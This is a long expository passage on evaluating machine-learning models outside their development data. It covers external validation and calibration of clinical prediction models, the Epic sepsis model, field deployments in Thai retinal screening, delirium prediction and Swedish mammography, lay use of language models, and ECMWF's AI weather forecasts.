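Some differences between seeds are visible on the ordinary test. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) reports three training runs of a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about musical performances. The runs had nearly identical validation losses, but their test accuracies were 97.3%, 91.6% and 99.1%. Most of the variation came from comparison questions. This is a weaker problem than underspecification in the strict sense, because a developer can detect it by measuring held-out test accuracy instead of relying on the loss.

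Repeated runs are rare for larger models because they take so much compute. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) makes this point about fine-tuning, and pretraining takes far more compute. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for most of its experiments, since those with three-billion-parameter models alone processed about 1.07 trillion tokens (pieces of text). It uses three random seeds only for the configuration that mattered most to its conclusions, and the effect under study kept its direction and approximate size across them.

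## Testing clinical models on records from new hospitals

The same training procedure can produce different versions of a clinical model, and a hospital that buys the model gets only one of them. The cheapest way to learn whether that version works there is to run it on records of the hospital's past patients, whose outcomes are already known. This is called external validation, and Zech and colleagues did it when they tested their pneumonia network on X-rays from Indiana. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that evaluators must apply the model exactly as its developers specified it. Refitting it to the new data would not show how well the original model works there.

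The test records also have to match the patients and information the model will be used with. If doctors will use a model before surgery to predict who will die afterwards, the test can use only information that was available before the operation. UK Biobank, a large British research collection, covers only people aged 40 to 69, so a good result there is weak evidence that a model will work for 80-year-olds.

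### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks sicker patients above healthier ones. A model that reports twice each patient's true risk has the same AUROC as one that reports the true risk, because both rank patients in the same order. But a doctor who uses the first model to treat everyone with a reported risk above 20% will treat everyone whose true risk is above 10%. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, therefore needs a separate check.

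One common check fits a line to the new patients' outcomes:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{observed risk})=a+b\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{predicted risk}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The calibration slope $b$ is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. This often happens when developers fit a model too closely to a small dataset.

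In one of two examples from Riley and colleagues, a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, developed on 2,188 patients, had an AUROC of 0.81 on 38,642 other patients from the same dataset. The total number of deaths was within about 1% of the prediction, but the calibration slope was 0.72. If patients with a predicted risk of 6% did die 6% of the time, a slope of 0.72 would mean that patients with a predicted risk of 50% died about 32% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 1% about 1.7% of the time.

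The other model predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among 686 German patients, its slope was 1.10, close enough to 1 given the small sample, but recurrences were 27% more common than predicted. Anyone with enough local outcome data can correct both kinds of error by estimating $a$ and $b$ and adjusting the predictions. The adjustment doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it cannot improve a poor AUROC.

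### How much intensive-care models lose

The broadest evidence on AUROC comes from *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025), a review of 572 studies that used machine learning to predict death, sepsis, organ failure or similar events in intensive care. Only 84, about 15%, tested the model at a hospital that had supplied no development data. For the 82 of these that reported AUROC, the review compared the model's AUROC at the hospitals that supplied development data with its AUROC at new hospitals.

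| Change in AUROC at new hospitals | |
|---|---|
| Average | −0.037 (95% interval −0.052 to −0.027) |
| Largest gain | +0.140 |
| Largest loss | −0.391 |
| Share losing more than 0.05 | 49.5% |
| Share gaining more than 0.05 | 5.5% |

The average loss of 0.037 is modest and would take a model from 0.85 to about 0.81. But about half of the models lost more than 0.05, so a buyer who subtracts 0.037 from the advertised figure will still overestimate performance about half the time or more. The average is smaller than the typical loss probably because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for sampling error and gives extreme results less weight. The worst loss, 0.391, would take a model from 0.90 to 0.51, which is about the same as guessing.

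Some of the loss may be unrelated to the new hospital, because where a study compared several algorithms, the review recorded the one with the best internal test score, and that score is likely to be slightly inflated. Other features of the review probably understate the loss. Researchers who plan an external test may build more robust models than the 488 groups that ran none, and AUROC can hide a practical failure. In a 2019 contest to predict sepsis, AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but on the contest's own measure, which rewarded timely warnings, the predictions there scored worse than making none.

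Four in five validated studies in the review used MIMIC, a public dataset from a single American hospital, and 43% used only MIMIC and eICU, another public American dataset. The review's average therefore mostly reflects models moved between a few American data sources.

If a model scores more than 0.05 higher at a new hospital, the patients there are probably easier to rank, and the model itself has not improved. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend also training a model on the new hospital's data and comparing the two models' scores there, which measures how far the original model falls short.

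Results can vary as much within one disease as across the whole field. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, reviewed 47 studies of intensive-care patients, 14 of which included an external test. One model's AUROC fell from 0.902 in internal testing to 0.889 in external testing, and another's fell from 0.787 to 0.656. A third scored 0.799 internally, then 0.763 and 0.676 in two external tests. If its developers had run only the first external test, they would have reported that the model generalizes well. Shi and colleagues rated 44 of the 47 studies as having a high risk of bias, so the internal scores are not reliable either.

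### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record-keeping software, supplies a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

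Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the results were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all stays. About 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases the model caught. Only 183 of the 843 patients with a correct alert had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

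Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, so a small sample does not explain the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It dated onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well under that definition by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating, especially as this version used antibiotics as an input. The Michigan team discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

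Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Some of the fall from Epic's figure to 0.63 is therefore not dataset shift in the usual sense. Epic's test might have given a similarly high figure on Michigan's own patients, because the prediction it tested is easier than the one doctors need.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before use, and that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

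The threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also does not affect AUROC, which summarises the ranking over all thresholds. The point about local tuning is stronger, because a model fitted to a hospital's own records may rank its patients better.

Michigan's result was not unusual. TechTarget describes a review of outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the individual results range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

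### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, and each hospital trains it on its own past patients. Epic also replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). In 2025, Danielle Currey and Yasir Tarabichi published a validation of the new version in the emergency department. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, covering 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. These hospitals had just switched their live alerts to the new version and kept the old one running silently for comparison.

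| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. This time the developer's figures were close to the results at the sites, though slightly too low for two of them. The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. All four sites had tuned the new model before testing it, so the study did not measure how it performs untuned.

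The threshold did not transfer between hospitals. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases using Emory's threshold.

Two features of the study may make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The clinical definition of sepsis also requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do so, so the model's alerts could produce some of the labels used to judge it. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the alerts had little effect on the labels, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already been receiving alerts from the old version.

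The AUROCs in the table also count each patient encounter once. When the researchers instead scored every 15-minute prediction on whether sepsis followed at any time during the stay, AUROC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. Staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours.

### Why results differ between hospitals

Hospitals differ in many ways at once, so a simple comparison cannot show which difference matters. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) held several things constant in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*. They trained the same simple model at each of the ten largest hospitals in eICU, using the same number of patients and the same 14 inputs from a patient's first day in intensive care. Then they tested each model at the other nine hospitals. They repeated the experiment with hospitals grouped into four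 regions of the United States.

| Median result in the new setting | Single hospitals | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in each dataset | 1,631 | 5,000 |
| AUROC | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Change in AUROC | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Calibration slope | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Difference in missed deaths between racial groups | 9 points | 4 points |

When models trained at one hospital were tested at another, their ranking of patients worsened less than their calibration. The middle half of the AUROC changes ranged from −0.065 to +0.032, and the model trained at the hospital with the most patients lost a median of 0.087. Training on groups of hospitals nearly removed the typical loss, but these regional models also had three times as much data, so the gain may not come from variety alone. Differences in performance between racial groups did not track the overall scores, so a hospital has to check them separately.

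Differences in how ill patients are, and with what, seem to affect how well sepsis models work. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the old version of Epic's model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The new version also did worse at Michigan and Oregon, which are specialist centres with complex patients. A typical patient there stayed about a day, compared with a few hours at Emory and MetroHealth. Patients who go home the same evening are probably easy to rank as low-risk. Longer stays also give the model more chances to raise a false alarm. The typical patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth.

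Prevalence affects the share of alerts that are correct, as in the earlier screening example. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of its alerts would have been correct instead of a fifth.

Hospitals also vary in how quickly they can take and process a blood count, which is why the first-hour rule removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but 10% at Emory. Of the 84 validated studies in the intensive-care review, 22 did not report how they handled missing values, so readers cannot tell whether missing data at a new hospital would affect those models.

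Written records also reflect local habits. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise notes that record a diagnosis of heart failure, an easier task than forecasting it. They used 1,400 notes from each of two Boston hospitals. A model trained at Beth Israel Deaconess had an AUROC of 0.968 at Massachusetts General, but one trained at Massachusetts General had an AUROC of 0.927 at Beth Israel Deaconess.

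The confidence intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Sample size and prevalence do not explain it either, because both hospitals supplied the same number of notes and almost the same number of positive ones (425 and 445). Differences in wording may have contributed. The models count phrases, including fragments of new-patient questionnaires. In the model trained on both hospitals, "CHF" (congestive heart failure) counted against the diagnosis when it followed empty square brackets, while the full name counted in favour when it followed empty round brackets. Such cues can mislead a model at a hospital that uses a different form. Beth Israel Deaconess's notes may also be harder for any model to classify.

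Billing codes also reflect local habits. Sumsion and colleagues cite an estimate that in about 40% of hospital stays with heart failure as the main billing code, the full record does not support the diagnosis. A model trained on such codes partly learns how a hospital bills.

Treatment changes outcomes. As surgeons improve, more patients survive, and a model fitted to older operations predicts too many deaths even if it still ranks patients correctly by risk. Treatment can also affect the label. In the 2026 sepsis study, a case counted only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so two hospitals with identical patients could report different sepsis rates.

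### The dispute over what external validation proves

Medical journals increasingly expect an external test, and some refuse to publish a new model without one. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues call this policy outdated and misinformed in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (BMJ, 2024). They argue that it encourages researchers to test on whatever data they can get, which may be too small a sample or come from the wrong kind of patient, and that such a test can mislead more than it informs. The heavy use of MIMIC gives this worry some support. An immediate external test may be unnecessary if developers built and properly checked the model on a large dataset that represents the patients doctors will use it on.

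A proper check, in their view, is usually not a random split. They simulated the development of a model that predicts death after injury, with samples of different sizes. With 200 patients, a 70/30 split leaves 140 to build the model and 60 to test it. At such sizes the test score varied widely and was usually well below what a model built on the whole dataset of about 20,000 achieved. The method they prefer uses every patient for development and then estimates how much the score flatters the model:

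1. Draw a random sample from the patients, with repeats, of the same size as the original group.
2. Build a new model on that sample in the same way as the original model.
3. Subtract its score on the original patients from its score on the sample. The difference is the optimism.
4. Repeat several hundred times and subtract the average optimism from the original model's score.

Correcting for overfitting does not show how well a model will perform at new hospitals. To estimate that, Collins and colleagues recommend leaving out one hospital or region at a time, building the model on the others and testing it on the one left out. A British model for COVID-19 patients was tested this way on 74,944 people in nine regions. AUROC ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77 across the regions, and the final model still used all the data. This is good evidence that the model would perform similarly in another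 British region, but much weaker evidence for a hospital in another country.

Ben Van Calster and colleagues made the opposing complaint in a 2023 paper, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. They argue that a model performs differently across places and years, so no number of successful tests can validate it permanently. Collins and colleagues, whose BMJ article Van Calster co-authored, also object to calling a model "validated" just because someone has run a validation study, and they say that each intended population needs its own test.

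The main disagreement is about when developers need new data. If a new hospital resembles those in a large, varied development set, training without one hospital at a time and testing on the one left out can give a reasonable forecast of performance at the new hospital. The Epic results show a limit of this method, because a test with the wrong definition of sepsis would have been wrong at every hospital left out. Choosing a threshold also requires local records when the right score is 14 at one hospital and 37 at another.

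More tests help, but published ones may not be a fair sample. Collins and colleagues suspect that researchers are less likely to publish a poor result for their own model, and that journals have little interest in validation studies. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious sign of such bias in intensive care. They suggest matching each test to a stated claim. For example, developers who want to sell a model in Germany should test it at a range of German hospitals, and a later failure in a country with fewer resources would not invalidate the German result.

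## Clinical systems in daily use

Testing a model on stored records shows only how it handles inputs that somebody collected, kept and labelled. A working clinic also has blurred photographs, hurried staff, slow internet connections and patients whose treatment changes because of the model's answer. Researchers have to study a system in use to see how much these factors matter.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

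Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the photographs to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that results for normal-looking images typically took one to two weeks. Google built a system that could in principle give a result within ten minutes. On stored Thai photographs, its false-negative rate was 23 percentage points lower than human graders', and its false-positive rate was 2 points higher.

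Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used Google's system. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to give no result for images below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

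An accuracy figure can leave out the images a system rejects. If a system rejects 210 of 1,000 photographs and has an accuracy of about 95% on the rest, only about 750 of the 1,000 get a correct answer. If the rejected images are the harder ones, a stricter rejection threshold raises the accuracy figure and leaves more patients without a result. A held-out test set of good scans does not reveal this trade-off, because the system would reject few of them.

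Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and spent time retaking or editing it. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse described a morning when her clinic screened only ten patients in two hours. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes one remedy that did not change the model. Eye specialists began reviewing ungradable images alongside the patient's records, so a bad photograph no longer led automatically to a referral.

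*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports an accuracy study that ran alongside these observations. The study analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its referral advice immediately, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. A separate group of retina specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. The results below are for sight-threatening retinopathy.

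| | System | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of positive results that are right | 79.2% | 75.6% |

Only the difference in sensitivity is larger than chance would readily explain. The system read Thai photographs at least as well as the specialists did, in the same programme where it had frustrated nurses. These findings are compatible, because accuracy in recognising disease does not measure how many patients get a usable answer. The study referred 31.5% of its patients, but that figure combines those with disease, those with poor vision and those whose photographs the system could not grade. The study also excluded anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph.

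### Tools that staff leave unopened

A tool can also fail because few people use it. Parker (2026), in *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients*, describes a *Nature Medicine* report on AI-TEC, a set of software agents. Tsinghua University and its hospital in Beijing introduced the agents into eye consultations in November 2025. Five types of agent help with tasks from recording symptoms before the visit to following up after it, and ophthalmologists still make the decisions.

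Adding 1,426 sharp, correctly labelled images improved the system more than nearly 27,000 earlier photographs of poorer quality with incomplete labels. Its AUROC for identifying eye diseases then exceeded 0.93. But five months after the launch, staff used it in only 41 of 1,113 examinations in a month, or under 4%. It required too many clicks and too much typing. The team simplified the interface, and the next month staff used the system in 259 of 1,126 examinations, or 23%. There was no comparison clinic, so reminders or renewed interest may explain part of the rise.

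Low use also makes accuracy harder to judge. If doctors open a tool only for puzzling cases, or only when the clinic is quiet, its results in the 41 examinations where they used it are a poor guide to how it would perform in the other 1,072.

Workers at Duke University's hospital were so overwhelmed by notifications that they had learned to dismiss pop-up warnings of sepsis, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Duke's developers therefore sent their new model's alerts to rapid response nurses, who contacted the doctors. The opposite mistake is automation bias, which *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) describes as doctors deferring to an algorithm when their own judgement would have been right. In both cases, the quality of care depends on which of the model's answers people act on, and testing the model alone does not measure that.

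### Language models in the hands of the public

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford compared language models' own answers with the answers people reached with the models' help. In a randomised study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, they gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models released in spring 2024, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

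Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They named relevant conditions less often than the control group, which did so in about 47% of cases, and chose the right action no more often.

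The conversations suggest two reasons. People often left out symptoms that mattered, and the models often mentioned a correct condition alongside wrong ones, leaving users unable to tell which was correct. The researchers also replaced the human participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real people, so a developer who tested only on them would still have overestimated how well the models would work with real users.

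The participants were healthy people acting out a written case, and someone in real pain might describe it in more detail or in less. Newer models may also ask better questions, so the size of the gap is specific to models from 2024. The direction of the gap is harder to dismiss, because both conditions used the same models and differed only in where the input came from and who read the output.

A study in *Science* used doctors' notes as input and got a much better result. According to the NPR story *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), researchers gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real emergency patients in Boston, and it outperformed two experienced physicians overall at diagnosis. Because clinicians had already asked the questions and written down the answers, the study supports using such a model on hospital records but is weak evidence of how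 well it would work for patients who type in their own symptoms.

### When the model changes the outcome

When doctors act on a model's predictions, they can prevent the predicted outcomes and make the model look less accurate. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 20 of the other 900. Doctors treat everyone the model flags and prevent three-quarters of the cases in that group, so only 10 flagged patients deteriorate.

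| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 10 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that seem right | 40% | 10% |
| Share of cases that the model seems to catch | 67% | 33% |

The alerts have prevented 30 of 60 cases, but an evaluator who looks only at the records after the launch will conclude that the model misses most cases and raises mostly false alarms. Retraining on those records could harm patients, because the new model would learn that patients of this type usually do well and stop flagging them, and they would lose the treatment that kept them well. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a similar problem in 2015. In their hospital data, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients because doctors gave them intensive care at once. A model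 that learned this pattern would have rated them as safe to send home.

Measured accuracy is instead biased upward when an alert prompts staff to look for the disease. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have delirium, a sudden state of confusion that staff often miss, and a model flags 200 patients at random. About 40 of the flagged patients have delirium, and a specialist team examines everyone flagged and finds all 40. Ward staff notice a quarter of the 160 cases among the other patients, which is another 40. The records now show delirium in 20% of flagged patients and 5% of the others. Judged against these records, the random model has an AUROC of about 0.66.

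Mount Sinai runs a model in its New York hospitals that predicts delirium risk. An alert from the model sends a specially trained team to assess the patient (Mount Sinai, *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction*). *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) reported on its use at the first hospital, where the monthly detection rate rose from 4.4% to 17.2%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Mount Sinai Deploys AI Model to Improve Delirium Detection*. A second hospital in the same group later ran the model live without retraining it, in a *JAMA Network Open* study summarised in Yesil's *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (2026).

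| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| Detection rate before the model | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Detection rate with the model | 17.2% | 19.6% |

Random flagging in the example reached an AUROC of only 0.66, so extra checking alone is unlikely to explain one above 0.9, although it may have raised it somewhat. The rise in detection is probably real too, since delirium can affect up to a third of hospital patients and staff had been recording far fewer cases than that.

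The evidence that patients benefited is much weaker. Danford (2025) reports in *Study: Machine learning quadruples delirium detection in hospitalized older adults* that patients at the first hospital received lower doses of sedatives after the launch, but their stays rose from 6.78 to 13.11 days. The researchers attribute the longer stays to sicker patients. That may be right, but if the patients changed so much, a before-and-after comparison can't show that the model led to the lower doses either. The study at the second hospital did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

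A randomised trial would separate the model's effect from a change in the patients. Narcity's *Delirium is often missed by health providers* (2026) describes one starting at 13 Ontario hospitals, where a calculator will identify high-risk patients for preventive care such as help with meals and walking. If the prevention works, fewer of these patients will become delirious than predicted, so the calculator will appear to overestimate their risk.

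### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest randomised test of a narrow medical AI system in use is the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to that method or to one supported by Transpara 1.7.0, a commercial program that scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, with the program's findings to help them.

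The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These include the cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
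|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that the new method would pass if they could rule out a rate of interval cancers more than 20% higher. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the method passed narrowly. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline was *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The saving in labour is clearer, with radiologists doing 44% less reading according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

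The higher sensitivity may overstate the benefit of AI. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, against 262 and 93 without it. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the remaining extra cancers may have been slow-growing tumours that would have surfaced after the two years, and finding them sooner is a benefit if early treatment helps. Others may never have caused trouble, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Later screening rounds could help show how many there were of each.

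MASAI is still strong evidence that a narrow system can perform well in clinical use. It compared whole screening methods on women attending routine screening and judged them mainly by cancers that appeared later. However, it tested only one version of one program in one country's screening service. Radiologists read every image, so the trial does not show that the program could safely clear women without them.

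### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of the pandemic

The results of a successful trial also reflect the period in which it ran. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from Epic's sepsis model, whose first version did poorly in the external validation there. COVID-19 had changed which patients were in hospital and how fever related to bacterial sepsis. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021.

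Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues then counted the model's alerts at 24 American hospitals in the three weeks before and after each admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The number of alerts per patient was therefore about 2.2 times as high as before, although nobody had changed the model.

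The increase in alerts does not show that the model had become less accurate. Cancelling operations removed many of the healthier patients, so those who remained were more likely to be seriously ill, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. If only the mix of patients had changed, the model would have been as accurate as before for any given patient. But if a virus now usually caused fever and fast breathing, the same alert would have called for different treatment, which is concept shift. Telling these apart requires diagnoses as well as alert counts. Whatever the cause, nurses had to answer twice as many alerts per patient.

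A model's performance can also hold steady on live data. HealthDay's *Model IDs Inpatients at Risk for Hypoglycemia Within 24 Hours* (2026) reports that a model for predicting dangerously low blood sugar did so when researchers at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles ran it on each day's records. Its performance was modest to begin with. In development, 23% of its alerts were correct and it caught 44% of cases.

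### Which results get published

These cases don't show how often clinical systems succeed in use, because most models never reach a live study. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a review that rated almost all of 232 COVID-19 prediction models at high or unclear risk of bias. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (2026) covers 29 studies, only a minority of which tested a model prospectively or in routine hospital care.

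The published evidence is skewed towards good results in some ways. Google's staff took part in both Thai studies, and Mount Sinai's staff evaluated Mount Sinai's model, so the evaluators had reasons to want the models to succeed. A hospital that drops a tool after a month has little reason to write a paper about it. Companies also publish figures on how widely their tools are used, such as Google's count of more than 600,000 screenings with its retinal model, which does not measure how many of the results were right.

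Editors are more likely to run a story about a surprising failure at a famous company than one about a tool that works as expected. The rejected images in Thailand made headlines about an AI that fell short in real life, but the failure became public because Google's own researchers published it.

Registering a study in advance gives some protection against both kinds of selection. MASAI's researchers registered their trial and fixed its main outcome and margin in the protocol, and Bean and colleagues also registered their plan. Either team would have found it hard to hide an unwelcome result or switch to a more favorable measure. Registration cannot correct for which systems get a trial at all, and those that do have usually done well in earlier tests.

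## Systems in use outside medicine: weather, driving and models that age

A weather service can score every forecast it issues against the weather that instruments record at the forecast time, whereas a hospital learns how a model performs in use only if someone decides to study it. Forecasts also do not change the weather, so these scores are free of the distortion that arises when doctors act on a model's warnings and change the outcomes.

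### Weather forecasts scored every day

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two forecasting systems in parallel. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) calculates the weather from the equations of physics. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in full operation since February 2025, is a neural network that learned from past weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours. The comparisons below come from *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) and *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026).

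| What the forecast covers | AIFS compared with IFS |
|---|---|
| Most quantities, several days ahead | Errors typically 5–15% smaller |
| Rain and snow | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day of extra warning |
| Large winter temperature errors outside the tropics | Typically 10–20% fewer, occasionally 50% fewer |
| Temperature in mountainous areas | Worse |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Errors substantially smaller |
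| Strength of tropical cyclones | Errors generally larger, because forecasts are too weak |

The physics-based temperature forecast has improved by about 1% a year, so the learned model's advantage equals roughly a decade of that progress. Haiden also checked temperatures against weather station readings. This is a stricter test than comparing forecasts with ECMWF's own estimates of the weather, because AIFS was trained on those estimates and might partly reproduce them.

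*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that machine-learned weather models mostly rely on ECMWF's physics-based estimates of the weather, both for training and to start each forecast. An upgrade to the physics-based system, the IFS, can therefore shift the learned model's inputs. Pinnington (2026), in *introduction to Direct Observation Prediction (AI-DOP)*, describes "rain pox", unphysical rain that appeared in AIFS forecasts after a change in the soil-moisture data it received. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that ECMWF's first attempt to retrain AIFS for the May 2026 IFS upgrade either overfitted or failed to learn the new data properly.

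Average scores contain few extreme events. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models with the high-resolution version of the physics-based IFS. It uses about 249,000 cases from 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke a location's 1979–2017 record for that month. Over the whole year, two of the three learned models beat the IFS on temperature at most forecast ranges, and all three beat it on wind. In the record-breaking cases, the IFS beat all three at almost every range.

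The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in training. Choosing cases by what happened can favour a model that forecasts too many extremes, so Zhang and colleagues also tested cases in which the forecast exceeded the record, and the IFS still performed better. The 249,000 cases are far from independent, because one heatwave breaks records at many neighbouring points, but the pattern was the same in 2018.

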